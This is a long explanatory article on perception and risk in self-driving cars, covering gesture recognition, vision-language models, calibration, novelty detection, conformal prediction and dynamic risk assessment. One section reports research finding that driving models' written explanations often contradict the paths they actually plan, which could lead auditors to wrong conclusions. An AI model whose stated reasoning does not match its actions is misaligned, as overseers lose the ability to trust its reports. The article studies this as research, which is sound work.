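Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, and to treat crossing in the middle of a block as a possible goal. It also removed the one-second delay. When Uber simulated the crash with newer software, the car identified the pedestrian 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the engineers already knew which crash they had to prevent. The simulation also combined several changes, so it does not show how much keeping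 the history helped.

### Why meaning is harder than detection

The Tempe car could have avoided the pedestrian without knowing what she was, because anything moving into its path was a reason to brake. In other situations, a car has to interpret what it detects. A police officer standing beside a junction with one palm raised is not in the car's path and may not be about to move. A car that detects him and correctly predicts that he will stay where he is can still drive through his signal if it doesn't recognize the raised palm as an instruction to stop.

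Police officers and road workers can override the normal rules. Tandon and colleagues note that an officer may overrule a traffic light, stop cars in the middle of a junction, or direct them through a lane they would not normally use. Human drivers recognise this authority from uniforms, gestures, flashing lights and barricades. Software has to detect the instruction, determine whether the person giving it has the authority to do so, and identify which rule it replaces.

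The robotaxi also has to work out whom the instruction is for. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer, 2025) distinguishes between what a person intends to do and what that person intends others to do. An officer may hold up one hand to stop the robotaxi and use the other to wave a bus through. Software that recognises both gestures but assigns them to the wrong vehicles would interpret them as telling the robotaxi to go and the bus to stop.

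Ordinary driving data contains few examples of people signaling to drivers. Pedestrians communicate explicitly in only 2.7 percent of road crossings, according to research that Bossen and colleagues cite. Some examples are also ambiguous. If an officer waves traffic forward while the light is green, you cannot tell from a recording of a car driving on whether the driver obeyed the officer or the light. A network trained on many such recordings could learn to follow the light and ignore the officer, and the mistake would show only when the two conflicted.

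Specialised gesture recognition works well in controlled conditions. Tandon and colleagues describe a neural network that recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97 percent of the time and took about 0.625 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels nearly nine metres in that time. The test used a limited, standard set of gestures, and it is unclear how well the method would work in smoke or bad weather, or when something partly hides the officer. Some robotaxis in service can already respond to police gestures, according to an independent review by the inspection company TÜV SÜD.

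Temporary signs and cones raise a similar problem, because they override information that is still in place. When cones close a lane, the painted arrow remains visible and the car's stored map still shows the lane as open, so the software has to give the cones priority over both. The US Department of Transportation's Work Zone Data Exchange can help by publishing lane closures and detours in a form that cars can use directly, but it covers only the places whose authorities take part. A car also can't depend on it for a closure that a road crew set up ten minutes ago.

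### What vision-language models add

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. It is a type of foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. It may have learned from the internet what a police officer's raised palm means, even if its driving data contains no example. It could supply some of the comprehension that the traditional pipeline lacks.

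Bossen and colleagues tested this with three models small enough to run on a single graphics card. An actor stood in front of a white wall and made eight gestures, such as "stop", "reverse" and "follow", in clips of one to four seconds. The models had to sort the gestures into nine classes. Their F1 scores, which penalise both missed gestures and false identifications and equal 1 for a perfect result, ranged from 0.14 to 0.39, compared with an expert baseline of 0.70.

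The low expert baseline suggests that some gestures were ambiguous even to people. The test was also very small, with only eight clips of one actor, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable than those tested. But the conditions were otherwise easy, with one nearby person in clear view and no traffic. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) still concluded that interpreting gestures from vision alone was not reliable enough for safety-critical decisions, though it used the same small collection of videos and so adds little independent evidence.

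Larger models show a similar gap between recognising objects and relating them. A car has to do both, for example to recognise a red light and to know whether it applies to its own lane. *Fine-Grained Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports scores on VLADBench, a benchmark that divides driving knowledge into ten areas. The best large model, a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, scored 71 percent on traffic signals, 50 percent on understanding behaviour and only 40 percent on how signals relate to other elements of the scene.

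Comparisons between machines and people need some care. *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026) reports tests of more than 25 models on over 2,600 driving scenarios. The best model, Qwen-VL-Max, answered 57 percent of questions correctly, close to the 62.5 percent that people answered correctly. Most people who can drive handle ordinary traffic far better than 62.5 percent would suggest, so the questions probably measured how well people and models could extract details from a sequence of images, which is only part of driving. Larger models did not always do better. GPT-4o scored 42 percent, while its smaller version, GPT-4o-Mini, scored 55 percent.

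A correct description can also leave out what a planner most needs. "A cyclist is ahead on the right" is true whether the cyclist is five metres away or fifty. Training a model for driving only through questions and answers does not require it to get distances right. The Qwen team's *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) argues that a model trained this way can describe a scene fluently but be imprecise about its three-dimensional layout.

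The team therefore added two modules to a general vision-language model with about four billion parameters. The first takes images from six or eight cameras and produces three-dimensional boxes around objects, an overhead map of the road, and an estimate of which parts of the surrounding space are occupied. The second combines the vision-language model's internal features with the car's recent movement and a navigation instruction, and produces a path of 50 points covering the next five seconds. Engineers can inspect the boxes and the map directly, which they can't do with distances implied by a sentence.

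The team first trained only the added perception module and left the original model unchanged. This produced limited three-dimensional perception, evidently because the original model's features did not make the layout of a street easy to recover. Training all the parts together improved the results. The finished model reached 43.95 percent mean average precision on nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Both missed objects and false detections lower this score, so it does not mean that the model missed 56 percent of objects. The model's road maps overlapped with the correct ones by an average of 61 percent, measured as the area that two regions share divided by the total area they cover.

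Qwen-Drive-1.0 also scored 90.7 on NAVSIM, a test of planned paths. High average scores like this are weak evidence of how a system handles unusual situations, because most driving is routine. In nuScenes, for instance, driving straight ahead and regular turns make up about 90 percent of manoeuvres.

### Understanding a closed lane and driving into it

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, built a benchmark from rare situations instead. Their KITScenes LongTail dataset contains 1,000 scenarios recorded over two years, including road closures, construction zones, accidents and bad weather. Each has six camera views and a written instruction, such as to overtake a truck. The researchers compare the path a model plans with several reference paths. A comfortable path like an expert's earns 10 points, the right manoeuvre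 at the wrong speed earns 7, and a reasonable path that ignores the instruction earns 4. Leaving the road earns 1 point and crashing earns 0. A jerky or winding path can lose up to 2 points.

Three driving models that do not reason in words averaged between 2.7 and 3.5 points, while four that can produce a written explanation averaged between 3.1 and 5.1. Reasoning seems to help with rare situations, but not reliably, since one of the reasoning models, AutoVLA, did worse than two of the models without it. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, three general-purpose models with no special training for driving, scored between 3.6 and 4.2. The best driving model, Alpamayo 2, scored only about halfway up the scale.

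The models' explanations often did not match the paths they planned. A model might write that part of its lane was closed ahead and that it would slow down and steer left, then plan a path straight ahead at the same speed. Wagner and colleagues used a small language model to extract the steering and acceleration actions from each explanation and compared them with the planned path. Depending on the model, at least one action did not match in 50 to 97 percent of scenarios.

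This range slightly overstates the problem, because a single mismatch among four actions counts as disagreement. On average, 50 to 77 percent of the actions matched. If each of the four actions matches independently 77 percent of the time, all four will match in only 35 percent of scenarios. Still, a planned path that contradicts even one stated action, such as braking, can be dangerous.

For eight of the ten models that Wagner and colleagues tested, the actions stated in the explanations, carried out with a simple model of vehicle movement, scored higher than the models' own paths. These models were apparently better at interpreting the scene than at planning a path through it. The exceptions were the two best planners, Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, whose paths were better than their explanations. Blocking the explanation from the part of Alpamayo 2 that generates the path hardly changed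 the model's score, so the explanation had little influence on the path.

Wagner and colleagues conclude that auditors can trust written reasoning more than people commonly assume. That is true of the reasoning's quality as a plan, but auditors usually want to know what the car will do. An engineer who read only the explanations could conclude that a model handles lane closures well when it actually plans to drive into one. The benchmark is also limited because other road users do not react to the planned path and no car follows it.

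*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) put general-purpose models in control of a real car. Four models had up to three attempts each at steering a Toyota Corolla slowly around a course of cones in a parking lot. They received camera images and sent commands for steering and speed. Only GPT-6 Astra finished the course, on its second attempt, and no other attempt got past the halfway point. Finishing was a notable advance for a model with no special training for driving, though the course had no moving traffic.

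If a model takes five seconds to process an image, a car moving at 10 km/h travels 14 metres in that time, so even a correct interpretation may describe a place the car has already left. Traditional driving software avoids most of this delay by running small, fast networks many times a second. A slower model may still be useful for working out what an unusual row of cones means, if faster software tracks where the cones are now.

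## How far the system can trust its own perception

If a camera network overlooks someone in fog, the planner receives the same output as it would if the lane were empty. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, point out that such a miss leaves no trace while the car is driving. A confidence score on each detected object can't reveal the miss, because an undetected object has no score.

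The car needs capability awareness, an estimate of how well its sensors and functions are working in the present conditions. This includes estimating how much it is probably failing to detect, which depends on the light, the weather and how closely the scene resembles the training data.

### Ignorance, noise and calibration

A network's uncertainty can be epistemic or aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge or data, and more evidence can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the observation itself, such as the blur around a distant cyclist, and more training data will not remove it. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) describes common ways to estimate each. Engineers can estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several networks separately and comparing their outputs, and aleatoric uncertainty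 by training one network to predict the size of its own error along with each output.

Suppose ten networks estimate the probability that a shape in the road is a person. If five estimate 95 percent and five estimate 5 percent, the average is 50 percent, but the disagreement suggests that the networks haven't learned enough about such shapes. If all ten estimate 50 percent, the image is probably too poor to show whether the shape is a person. More training data can reduce the first kind of uncertainty, while the second calls for a better sensor or a slower approach. That second kind is irreducible only for a given sensor, since a radar may clearly detect what a camera can't.

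Ries and colleagues argue that aleatoric uncertainty is more useful than epistemic uncertainty during operation, because epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the model improves. That is reasonable for familiar scenes. But the network's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is also learned, so in an unfamiliar scene it may be just as wrong as the detection.

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right:

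P(real object | stated probability = *p*) = *p*

In a well-calibrated detector, about 80 percent of the detections given a probability of 80 percent are real objects. Calibration is different from accuracy. If 65 percent of a detector's detections were real and it gave every one a probability of 65 percent, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help separate the real detections from the false ones.

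Taylor and colleagues fitted a model that converts the outputs of a detector, YOLOv8x, into calibrated probabilities. The car keeps a detection if its probability is at least 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the number of false alarms that engineers would accept to avoid one missed object. If λ is 10, the cut-off is 1/11, or 9.1 percent. On BDD100K, a public collection of driving images, the model's probabilities differed from the real frequencies by 0.11 percentage points on average. But in foggy photographs from a different collection, 17 percent of the detections near the 9.1 percent cut-off were real. The model's probabilities for these detections were too low by almost half, so the car would discard some detections that were worth keeping under the engineers' trade-off.

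### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Because calibration can fail on images unlike those used to establish it, engineers add a separate test for novelty. Dietterich describes two families of methods. A distance-based method measures how far a new input *x* is from the nearest example in the training set *D*. A density-based method fits a probability distribution *P* to the training data and measures how improbable the new input is:

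distance score = the smallest *d*(*x*, *x′*) for any *x′* in *D*

density score = −log *P*(*x*)

A high score on either means that the input is unfamiliar. Detectors compare features, the hundreds of numbers that a network computes from an image before it classifies the object. Comparing raw pixels is not useful because two photographs of the same cone in different light can differ at every pixel.

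Lee and Kang (2026) explain how to calculate one widely used score, the Mahalanobis distance, in *Dataset identity, not novelty*. Engineers run the training images through the network, scale each image's feature vector to the same length, and average the vectors for each class. They also measure how much each feature varies around those averages and how the features vary together. For a new image, the detector calculates the distance to each class average in units of this variation and uses the smallest as the score.

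Suppose two unrelated features normally vary by 1 and 0.1. If an image differs from the nearest average by 0.5 on both, that difference is half the normal variation for the first feature and five times the normal variation for the second. The image's distance is √(0.5² + 5²), or about 5, so it counts as unfamiliar almost entirely because of the feature that normally varies less.

Engineers then choose a threshold, often one that accepts 95 percent of familiar images. The other 5 percent cause false alarms, about one every two seconds at ten images a second, and a car that braked at every alarm would endanger the traffic behind it. The alarms are also harder to use because novel images are rare. Suppose one image in 1,000 is novel and the detector catches 83 percent of the novel ones. In 100,000 images it will flag 83 novel images and 4,995 familiar ones, so fewer than 2 percent of its alarms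 will be real.

### Why novel objects can look familiar

A network learns only the features it needs for its training task, and these may not separate a new kind of object from the known ones. Dietterich illustrates this with an experiment he and Guyer ran on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They treated six classes as known and four as novel. Images of the known classes moved outwards from the centre of the network's feature space. Most of the novel images stayed near the centre, but others landed among the known classes.

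Novel images were therefore often surrounded by familiar ones, but a distance-based detector relies on them being far away. *SphOR* (2025) describes the same difficulty and suggests that if a network concentrates on attributes that several classes share, it can place an unseen class close to those classes. For example, a network that has learned to recognise people by their upright shape may give a rider on a motorised one-wheeled board nearly the same features as a pedestrian.

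If the network produces exactly the same features for the rider and the pedestrian, any score calculated from those features will also be the same, and no formula or threshold can separate the two. No detector is therefore guaranteed to catch all novelty, a limit that Dietterich acknowledges even though he considers the methods mature. He recommends training on as much varied data as possible, so that the network has features that can describe unfamiliar objects. This should reduce the overlap, but engineers cannot check the features against objects that nobody has thought of.

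### How well detectors work

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built an especially hard test from labelling mistakes in ImageNet. They found 655 images of things outside its 1,000 classes, such as a small fish, the Denison barb, labelled "electric ray". The table compares this test with older ones, using the EVA02-L classifier, a threshold that accepts 95 percent of familiar images, and whichever of 21 detectors did best on each test.

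| Source of novel images | Novel images accepted as familiar |
|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% |
| NINCO, a set checked by hand | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

Images in Fi-ImageNet-1k are harder to recognize as novel than typical new inputs because people had already mistaken them for known classes. However, every row shows the best of 21 detectors, picked after seeing the results. This overstates the performance an engineer can expect, since an engineer has to pick a detector beforehand.

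Some vision-language models did better. The researchers had SigLIP2-g compare each image with the names of the 1,000 known classes and with nearly 20,000 names of similar things suggested by a GPT model. The method accepted an image as familiar if the known names accounted for a large enough share of its total similarity to all the names. It still accepted 51 percent of the novel images, the best result for any practical method in the study. When the researchers supplied the correct names of the novel objects, the figure fell to 6 percent.

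This result qualifies the finding about overlapping features. *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection* (2022) divides the task into learning good features and finding a good scoring rule. SigLIP2-g's features were evidently good enough to separate most of these images, but the scoring rule failed because it lacked the right words. However, engineers can't supply the name of an object they haven't anticipated.

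Reported scores can also be too high because of how researchers tune their detectors. Lee and Kang measured this with AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random novel image a higher novelty score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50 percent. With ImageNet networks, a detector tuned on half of a novel dataset scored 98.9 percent on the other half, but 91.7 percent on a dataset not used for tuning. An untuned formula scored 89.1 percent, so about three quarters of the apparent gain from tuning had come from learning to recognise a particular dataset. With networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the tuned detector's score fell from 94.5 to 74.7 percent, below the untuned formula's 80.8 percent.

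In road scenes, the detector also has to mark which pixels belong to the unfamiliar object. Simple methods do this badly. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports F1 scores below 15 percent for plain confidence and for Mahalanobis distance on SegmentMeIfYouCan, a benchmark of unexpected objects on roads.

More specialised detectors do far better, at least on the road. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) speeds up one that combines distance and density. The detector compares each small patch of an image with 1,000 stored prototypes for every known class, such as road or car, and flags any patch that is improbable under every class. At reduced resolution, the faster version can process 75 images a second on a small onboard computer. Its average precision was 87 percent when only the road area was counted, as in the standard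 benchmarks, but false alarms elsewhere reduced it to 0.2 percent over the whole image. A car could ignore alarms away from the road, but it would then rely on other software to find the road's edges and would get no warning of objects about to enter the road.

Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, argue that existing detectors can overlook familiar objects in dangerous places, such as a traffic cone or a rubbish bin standing in a lane, because they look mainly for unusual textures. They made over 6,000 training images by moving roadside objects onto the road. On SegmentMeIfYouCan's general-anomaly benchmark, their detector wrongly flagged 2.5 percent of ordinary pixels while catching 95 percent of anomalous ones, compared with 54 percent for the original PixOOD. But on another benchmark, with many very small obstacles, PixOOD had an average precision of 94 percent and LARAD only 78, so an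 engineer choosing between them would need to know which kind of obstacle to expect.

### Comparing live data with training data

SafeML, introduced in 2020, uses a statistical test to compare the data a system is receiving with its training data. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a network that reads speed-limit signs. After the network classifies a sign, SafeML compares the colours in the image with those in training images of the class the network chose. It relies on the network's choice because nobody has labelled the sign with its true class for the car.

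The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average amount that one set of values would have to move to match another. For two sets of equal size, you sort both and average the differences. If three live pixels have brightness 10, 20 and 30, and three training pixels have 40, 60 and 80, the differences are 30, 40 and 50, so the distance is 40.

Some distance is normal, so SafeML also needs to establish how much is too much. It draws many random samples from the training data, a technique called bootstrapping, and measures how far each sample is from the training data as a whole:

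*p* = (number of random samples at least as far away as the live image) / (total number of random samples)

If 4 samples out of 1,000 are at least as far away, *p* is 0.004. The software repeats the test for red, green and blue, and flags the image as unreliable if any of the three *p* values is 0.01 or less.

In one case the network read a dark, low-contrast image of a 70 km/h sign as 60, and SafeML flagged it on all three colours. A risk model could then switch the vehicle to a more cautious mode even though its speed and following distance looked acceptable. In one set of results, however, the network had correctly read two of the eight images that SafeML flagged. The researchers also mention that SafeML occasionally missed errors. The sample is too small to give a useful error rate.

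This version suits fog, glare and darkness, which change the colours of a whole image. It is much less suited to a changed layout, because rearranging an image's pixels doesn't change their distribution, and moving a row of cones from the verge into the lane hardly changes it. Other researchers have built versions that compare a network's internal features, which could capture some of the layout but would bring back the problem of overlapping features.

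### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Novelty detectors and SafeML produce warnings. Conformal prediction produces a range of answers, with a guarantee of how often the range will contain the true one. Ries and colleagues describe a version that works with any finished model:

1. Choose an acceptable error rate α, such as 10 percent.
2. Run the model on *n* labelled examples that it did not train on, and record the size of each error.
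3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it *q*.
4. For each new prediction, report the range from *q* below it to *q* above it.

With 99 examples and an α of 10 percent, *q* is the 90th smallest error. If *q* is 1.2 metres and the model places a pedestrian 20 metres away, the system reports a distance between 18.8 and 21.2 metres. The guarantee is:

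P(the range contains the true value) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every order of the calibration examples and the new one is equally likely. When all 100 errors are sorted, the new error is therefore equally likely to be in any position, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even if the model is poor, though its ranges will then be wide.

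The box around a detected object has four edges. If each edge has a 10 percent chance of falling outside its range, the guarantee that all four fall within their ranges is only 60 percent. Ries and colleagues measured between 69 and 75 percent. To guarantee 90 percent for the whole box, an engineer has to limit the chance of error to 2.5 percent per edge. The researchers also found that dividing each error by the network's own estimate of noise made the ranges fit better, because they became narrow for clear objects and wide for blurred ones.

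The guarantee is an average over all inputs. A system could cover the true value 93 percent of the time in clear weather and 33 percent of the time in fog, and still reach 90 percent overall if fog made up 5 percent of the data. In a week when half the driving was in fog, coverage would fall to 63 percent.

Distribution shift of this kind breaks exchangeability. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that coverage can drop below its target when only the mix of classes changes and the images within each class stay the same. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains that coverage falls when hard cases become more common and rises when easy ones do. In *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), predictions of vehicle movement calibrated on slow traffic covered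 99.8 percent of cases in fast traffic, against a target of 90 percent. Fast traffic is easier to predict because it mostly goes straight, so calibrating on fast traffic and driving in slow traffic would presumably have pushed coverage below the target.

Engineers can restore the guarantee by calibrating again on labelled data from the new conditions. Taylor and colleagues did this for weather and darkness with a related method that limits the average share of objects a detector misses, which they set at 20 percent. A single confidence threshold for all weather missed 25 percent of objects in fog, and one calibrated on clear days missed 28 to 36 percent at night. Separate thresholds for each condition brought the misses back within the limit, but at night they produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. In some conditions the detector could not find 11 to 18 percent of the objects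 at any threshold, so a limit much stricter than 20 percent would have been impossible.

The car also has to identify the conditions it is driving in before it can choose the right threshold. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate the weather from camera images alone, but their estimators could not distinguish fog from other conditions.

### A separate estimate for each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, estimate how reliable a component is in each situation that it may meet. Engineers divide the operational design domain by conditions such as weather and time of day, and each combination is one situation. For each situation they count the component's successes, *r*, and failures, *s*, and calculate:

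*b* = *r* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

*u* = *W* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

*E* = *b* + *a*·*u*

Here *b* is the belief that the component will succeed, *u* is the uncertainty and *E* is the expected success rate. The prior weight *W* works like a number of imaginary observations that represent the engineers' assumptions before they have data. The base rate *a* is the success rate they assume for those observations. Herd and colleagues normally use a *W* of 2 and an *a* of 0.5, so the calculation starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The formulas come from subjective logic, which safety engineers also use to weigh whole safety arguments.

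Herd and colleagues applied them to a YOLOv12 detector on BDD100K images, counting each labelled person as one trial. The success rate is therefore the detector's recall, the share of labelled people it finds.

| Situation | People found (*r*) | People missed (*s*) | Uncertainty (*u*) | Expected recall (*E*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.0001 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.0005 | 0.650 |
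| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.005 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.083 | 0.250 |

For fog at dawn or dusk, *b* is 5/24 (0.208) and *u* is 2/24 (0.083). Adding half of *u* to *b* gives an expected recall of 0.25. The pooled estimate of 0.653 is far too high for a car in this fog, even though its stated uncertainty is almost zero. A car that used the estimate for these conditions could slow down before it detected anyone.

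Even with a *u* of only 0.083, there is a 95 percent chance under the same statistical model that the true recall is between roughly 10 and 44 percent. The top of that range is far below 65 percent, so the evidence already points to a real weakness, although Herd and colleagues treat the situation mainly as one that needs more testing. The range is probably too narrow, because the model treats the 22 people as independent trials and several of them may have been in the same image.

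Assumptions matter more when there is very little evidence. Changing the assumed value *a* from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the expected recall in the foggy situation from 0.22 to 0.28, but leaves the clear daytime figure at 0.65. The test images contained only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. A plain success rate would be zero, while the formulas give an expected rate of 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67. The high uncertainty reflects the lack of proper testing in this situation.

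CUBICS can also combine the results for each situation into one overall figure, weighted by how often each situation occurs. For the person detector, this gives the same expected recall as pooling, 0.653, but about 21 times the uncertainty, because it retains the uncertainty about rarely observed situations.

### When the system mistakes the situation

A car can't always distinguish fog from light rain, so CUBICS divides each new observation between the possible situations. If the car estimates an 80 percent chance of fog and a 20 percent chance of light rain, one missed person counts as 0.8 of a failure in fog and 0.2 of a failure in light rain.

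Dividing the evidence this way works only if the probabilities are about right. To test what happens when they are wrong, Herd and colleagues moved up to half of the clear daytime evidence into other situations. The estimate for snow at night, which already had plenty of data, changed moderately, but the estimate for fog at dawn or dusk was much more sensitive. By the formulas, misfiling just 1 percent of the clear daytime evidence as fog at dawn or dusk would add about 28 successes and 15 failures and raise the expected recall from 0.25 to 0.51.

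In Herd and colleagues' formula, *r* and *s* appear only in the denominator of the uncertainty *u*, so any added evidence lowers *u*, even evidence assigned to the wrong situation. They report instead that uncertainty rises as more evidence goes to the wrong situation, and they take this as protection against false confidence. In the 1 percent example, however, *u* falls from 0.083 to 0.030. The estimate becomes both more optimistic and more confident in the conditions where the car most needs a warning.

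The person-detector results avoid this problem because they use the dataset's own weather labels and hand-marked positions for every pedestrian. A car in traffic has neither, so missed people have to be counted through later labelling or with another sensor that detected them.

Dividing the domain finely enough is also difficult. Eight conditions with four values each would produce 65,536 situations, more than twice the number of labelled people in the whole test, so most situations would have no data and their estimates would only reflect the engineers' assumptions. CUBICS also gives old observations the same weight as new ones, so an estimate can stay high after a detector has got worse.

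Herd and colleagues have evaluated only single components and leave combinations to future work. If a detector finds 25 percent of people in individual images and its misses are independent, it has a 94 percent chance of finding a given pedestrian at least once in ten images. In fog, the misses are probably not independent.

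## Estimating risk while the situation changes

A pedestrian detector that fails in fog is much more dangerous beside a school than on an empty industrial road. To choose a speed, a robotaxi has to estimate both how reliable its perception is and how much harm a mistake could do in that place. Carmakers have traditionally assessed the possible harm once, at design time, and built the vehicle for the worst case. Dynamic risk assessment means estimating the likelihood and severity of harm during operation, based on the current situation.

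### Rating hazards at design time

Under ISO 26262, a hazard analysis starts with a malfunction and the situations in which it could happen. Engineers rate each combination on three scales. Severity ranges from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that people may not survive). Exposure, from E0 to E4, reflects how often a vehicle is in that situation. Controllability, from C0 to C3, reflects how easily the people involved, usually the driver, could still avoid the harm. At C3, avoiding it would be difficult or impossible.

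A table in the standard converts the ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which determines how rigorously engineers must develop and test the parts concerned. Level A is the least demanding and D the most. If no rating is zero, adding the three numbers gives the same level as the table: 7 is A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D. For totals below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

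Trapp applies the method to a cruise control that accelerates by itself at more than 2 metres per second squared for more than a second.

| Situation | Exposure | Controllability | Severity | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City, stopping at a pedestrian crossing | E4 | C3 | S2 | C |
| Highway | E4 | C1 | S3 | B |

A highway crash would be more severe, but a highway driver can usually brake in time, while a driver already approaching a crossing can do very little. The car uses the same cruise control on both roads, so engineers have to develop it to level C, even if the car spends nearly all its time on highways.

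The ratings are matters of judgement, and one mistake can change the level a lot. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark of language models that carry out hazard analyses, includes a case where a car travelling at 40 km/h is slowing down and someone is crossing 33 metres ahead. Experts rated the situation C1, giving level B. A model rated it C3, giving level D, apparently because its rating reflected how bad a collision would be and not the room to avoid one. The experts' rating looks right, since a car braking at a moderate 4 metres per second squared would need only about 15 metres to stop, plus the driver's reaction distance.

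Controllability is harder to rate for a robotaxi, which has no driver. If engineers therefore change the highway rating in Trapp's example from C1 to C3, the level rises from B to D, and the highway becomes the more demanding case. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes collecting two other kinds of evidence for driverless cars: how reliably the system can hand over to a backup in the time available, and how well other road users can understand what the car is doing. This evidence would supplement the official rating without lowering it. The paper also warns against counting a backup twice, first as a reason to call the hazard controllable and then as the measure that deals with it.

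### From the worst case to the current case

The same malfunction can be more or less dangerous from one minute to the next. *Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019) gives the example of an airbag that goes off for no reason. If a person is driving, it can distract her as well as hit her, but if the car is driving itself, the only danger is the impact. Gleirscher argues that engineers can tabulate such cases at design time, but an autonomous machine will have to reassess some of them continuously as it operates.

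Trapp moves the hazard analysis into the car. Software estimates the probability that the car is in a city, on a highway, in rain, or travelling at high or low speed. It combines these probabilities into ratings for the current moment using fuzzy inference, which allows a situation to belong partly to several categories. If the car can rule out the pedestrian crossing, it can drop the requirements that apply only there.

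The basic calculation behind a situation-based estimate is a weighted average:

P(harm) = sum over all situations of P(situation, given the observations) × P(harm, given the situation)

Suppose an unintended acceleration would injure someone 30 percent of the time at a city crossing and 1 percent of the time on a highway. A car's satellite position fits both an elevated highway and a city crossing underneath it, and the software estimates a 90 percent chance that the car is on the highway. The probability that an unintended acceleration would injure someone is then 0.9 × 1 percent plus 0.1 × 30 percent, or 3.9 percent. Most of this comes from the less likely location. Software that assumed the car was in the most likely location would put the probability at 1 percent, about a quarter of that.

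Even the average can be too lenient, because a common harmless situation can outweigh a rare dangerous one. A stricter rule requires the risk to be acceptable in every situation the car can't rule out. With a 10 percent chance of being on the street, the car would have to drive as if it were there, and its estimate wouldn't help until it could exclude the street almost completely.

Trapp argues for adaptive safety in Fraunhofer's *The Story of Resilience, Part 4* (2023), using the example of a small driverless bus in a crowd. Above 5 km/h, the bus stops whenever a pedestrian comes too close. With that rule alone, it could never set off again in a busy square, so from a standstill it switches to a different safety concept, in which it checks whether people are paying attention and creeps forward into gaps as they move aside. Engineers worked out both concepts beforehand, and the bus only selects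 between them.

Trapp thinks this division of labour is essential. A car may calculate collision probabilities, but people should decide which probability is acceptable and write the rules that follow from it. He argues that all existing systems keep to this division, including those whose developers advertise "dynamic risk assessment". The division seems sensible, but it is less clear when a neural network supplies the probabilities, because nobody wrote the rule that turns a camera image into a 2 percent chance of a collision.

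### How a Bayesian network turns observations into risk

Many runtime risk models are Bayesian networks. As Arshadizadeh and colleagues explain, such a network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow runs from one quantity to another that it directly influences. The arrows may not form a loop. Every node has a table with its probabilities for each combination of values of the nodes that point to it, and multiplying the relevant entries gives the probability of any complete set of values:

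P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = P(*x*₁ | its parents) × … × P(*x*ₙ | its parents)

When the car observes something, the software fixes that node and recalculates the others by Bayes' theorem:

P(*q* | *e*) = P(*q*, *e*) / P(*e*)

Here *e* is the evidence and *q* is the quantity of interest.

Take a small invented network in which fog influences both the contrast of the camera image and the chance of missing a pedestrian. Fog is present 5 percent of the time. The image has low contrast 90 percent of the time in fog and 10 percent of the time in clear air. The car misses 20 percent of pedestrians in fog and 1 percent in clear air. When it records a low-contrast image, the probability of fog is:

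(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.32

The chance of missing a pedestrian is then 0.32 × 20 percent plus 0.68 × 1 percent, or about 7 percent, compared with 2 percent before the observation. If someone steps out at one crossing in 1,000 and half of all misses lead to a collision, the collision risk at each crossing rises from 10 in a million to about 36 in a million. Engineers can program the car to slow down when the risk passes a threshold between these two values.

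*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) presents a larger network for automated valet parking, in which the driver leaves the car at a drop-off point and it parks itself. The main safety requirement is that a moving car must not collide with a pedestrian. The method has four steps.

1. Engineers list the abilities the car needs, such as detecting an obstacle, and the conditions that affect each one, such as rain, fog, lighting and the angle of the sun.
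2. They analyse a hazard, in this case a pedestrian hidden by another object, and draw a fault tree, which traces a harmful event back through AND and OR gates to its possible causes.
3. They convert the tree into a Bayesian network. Each event becomes a node, and each gate becomes a probability table. For an AND gate, the probability of the output is the product of the probabilities of the inputs. Experts supply the first set of numbers, and simulations can refine them.
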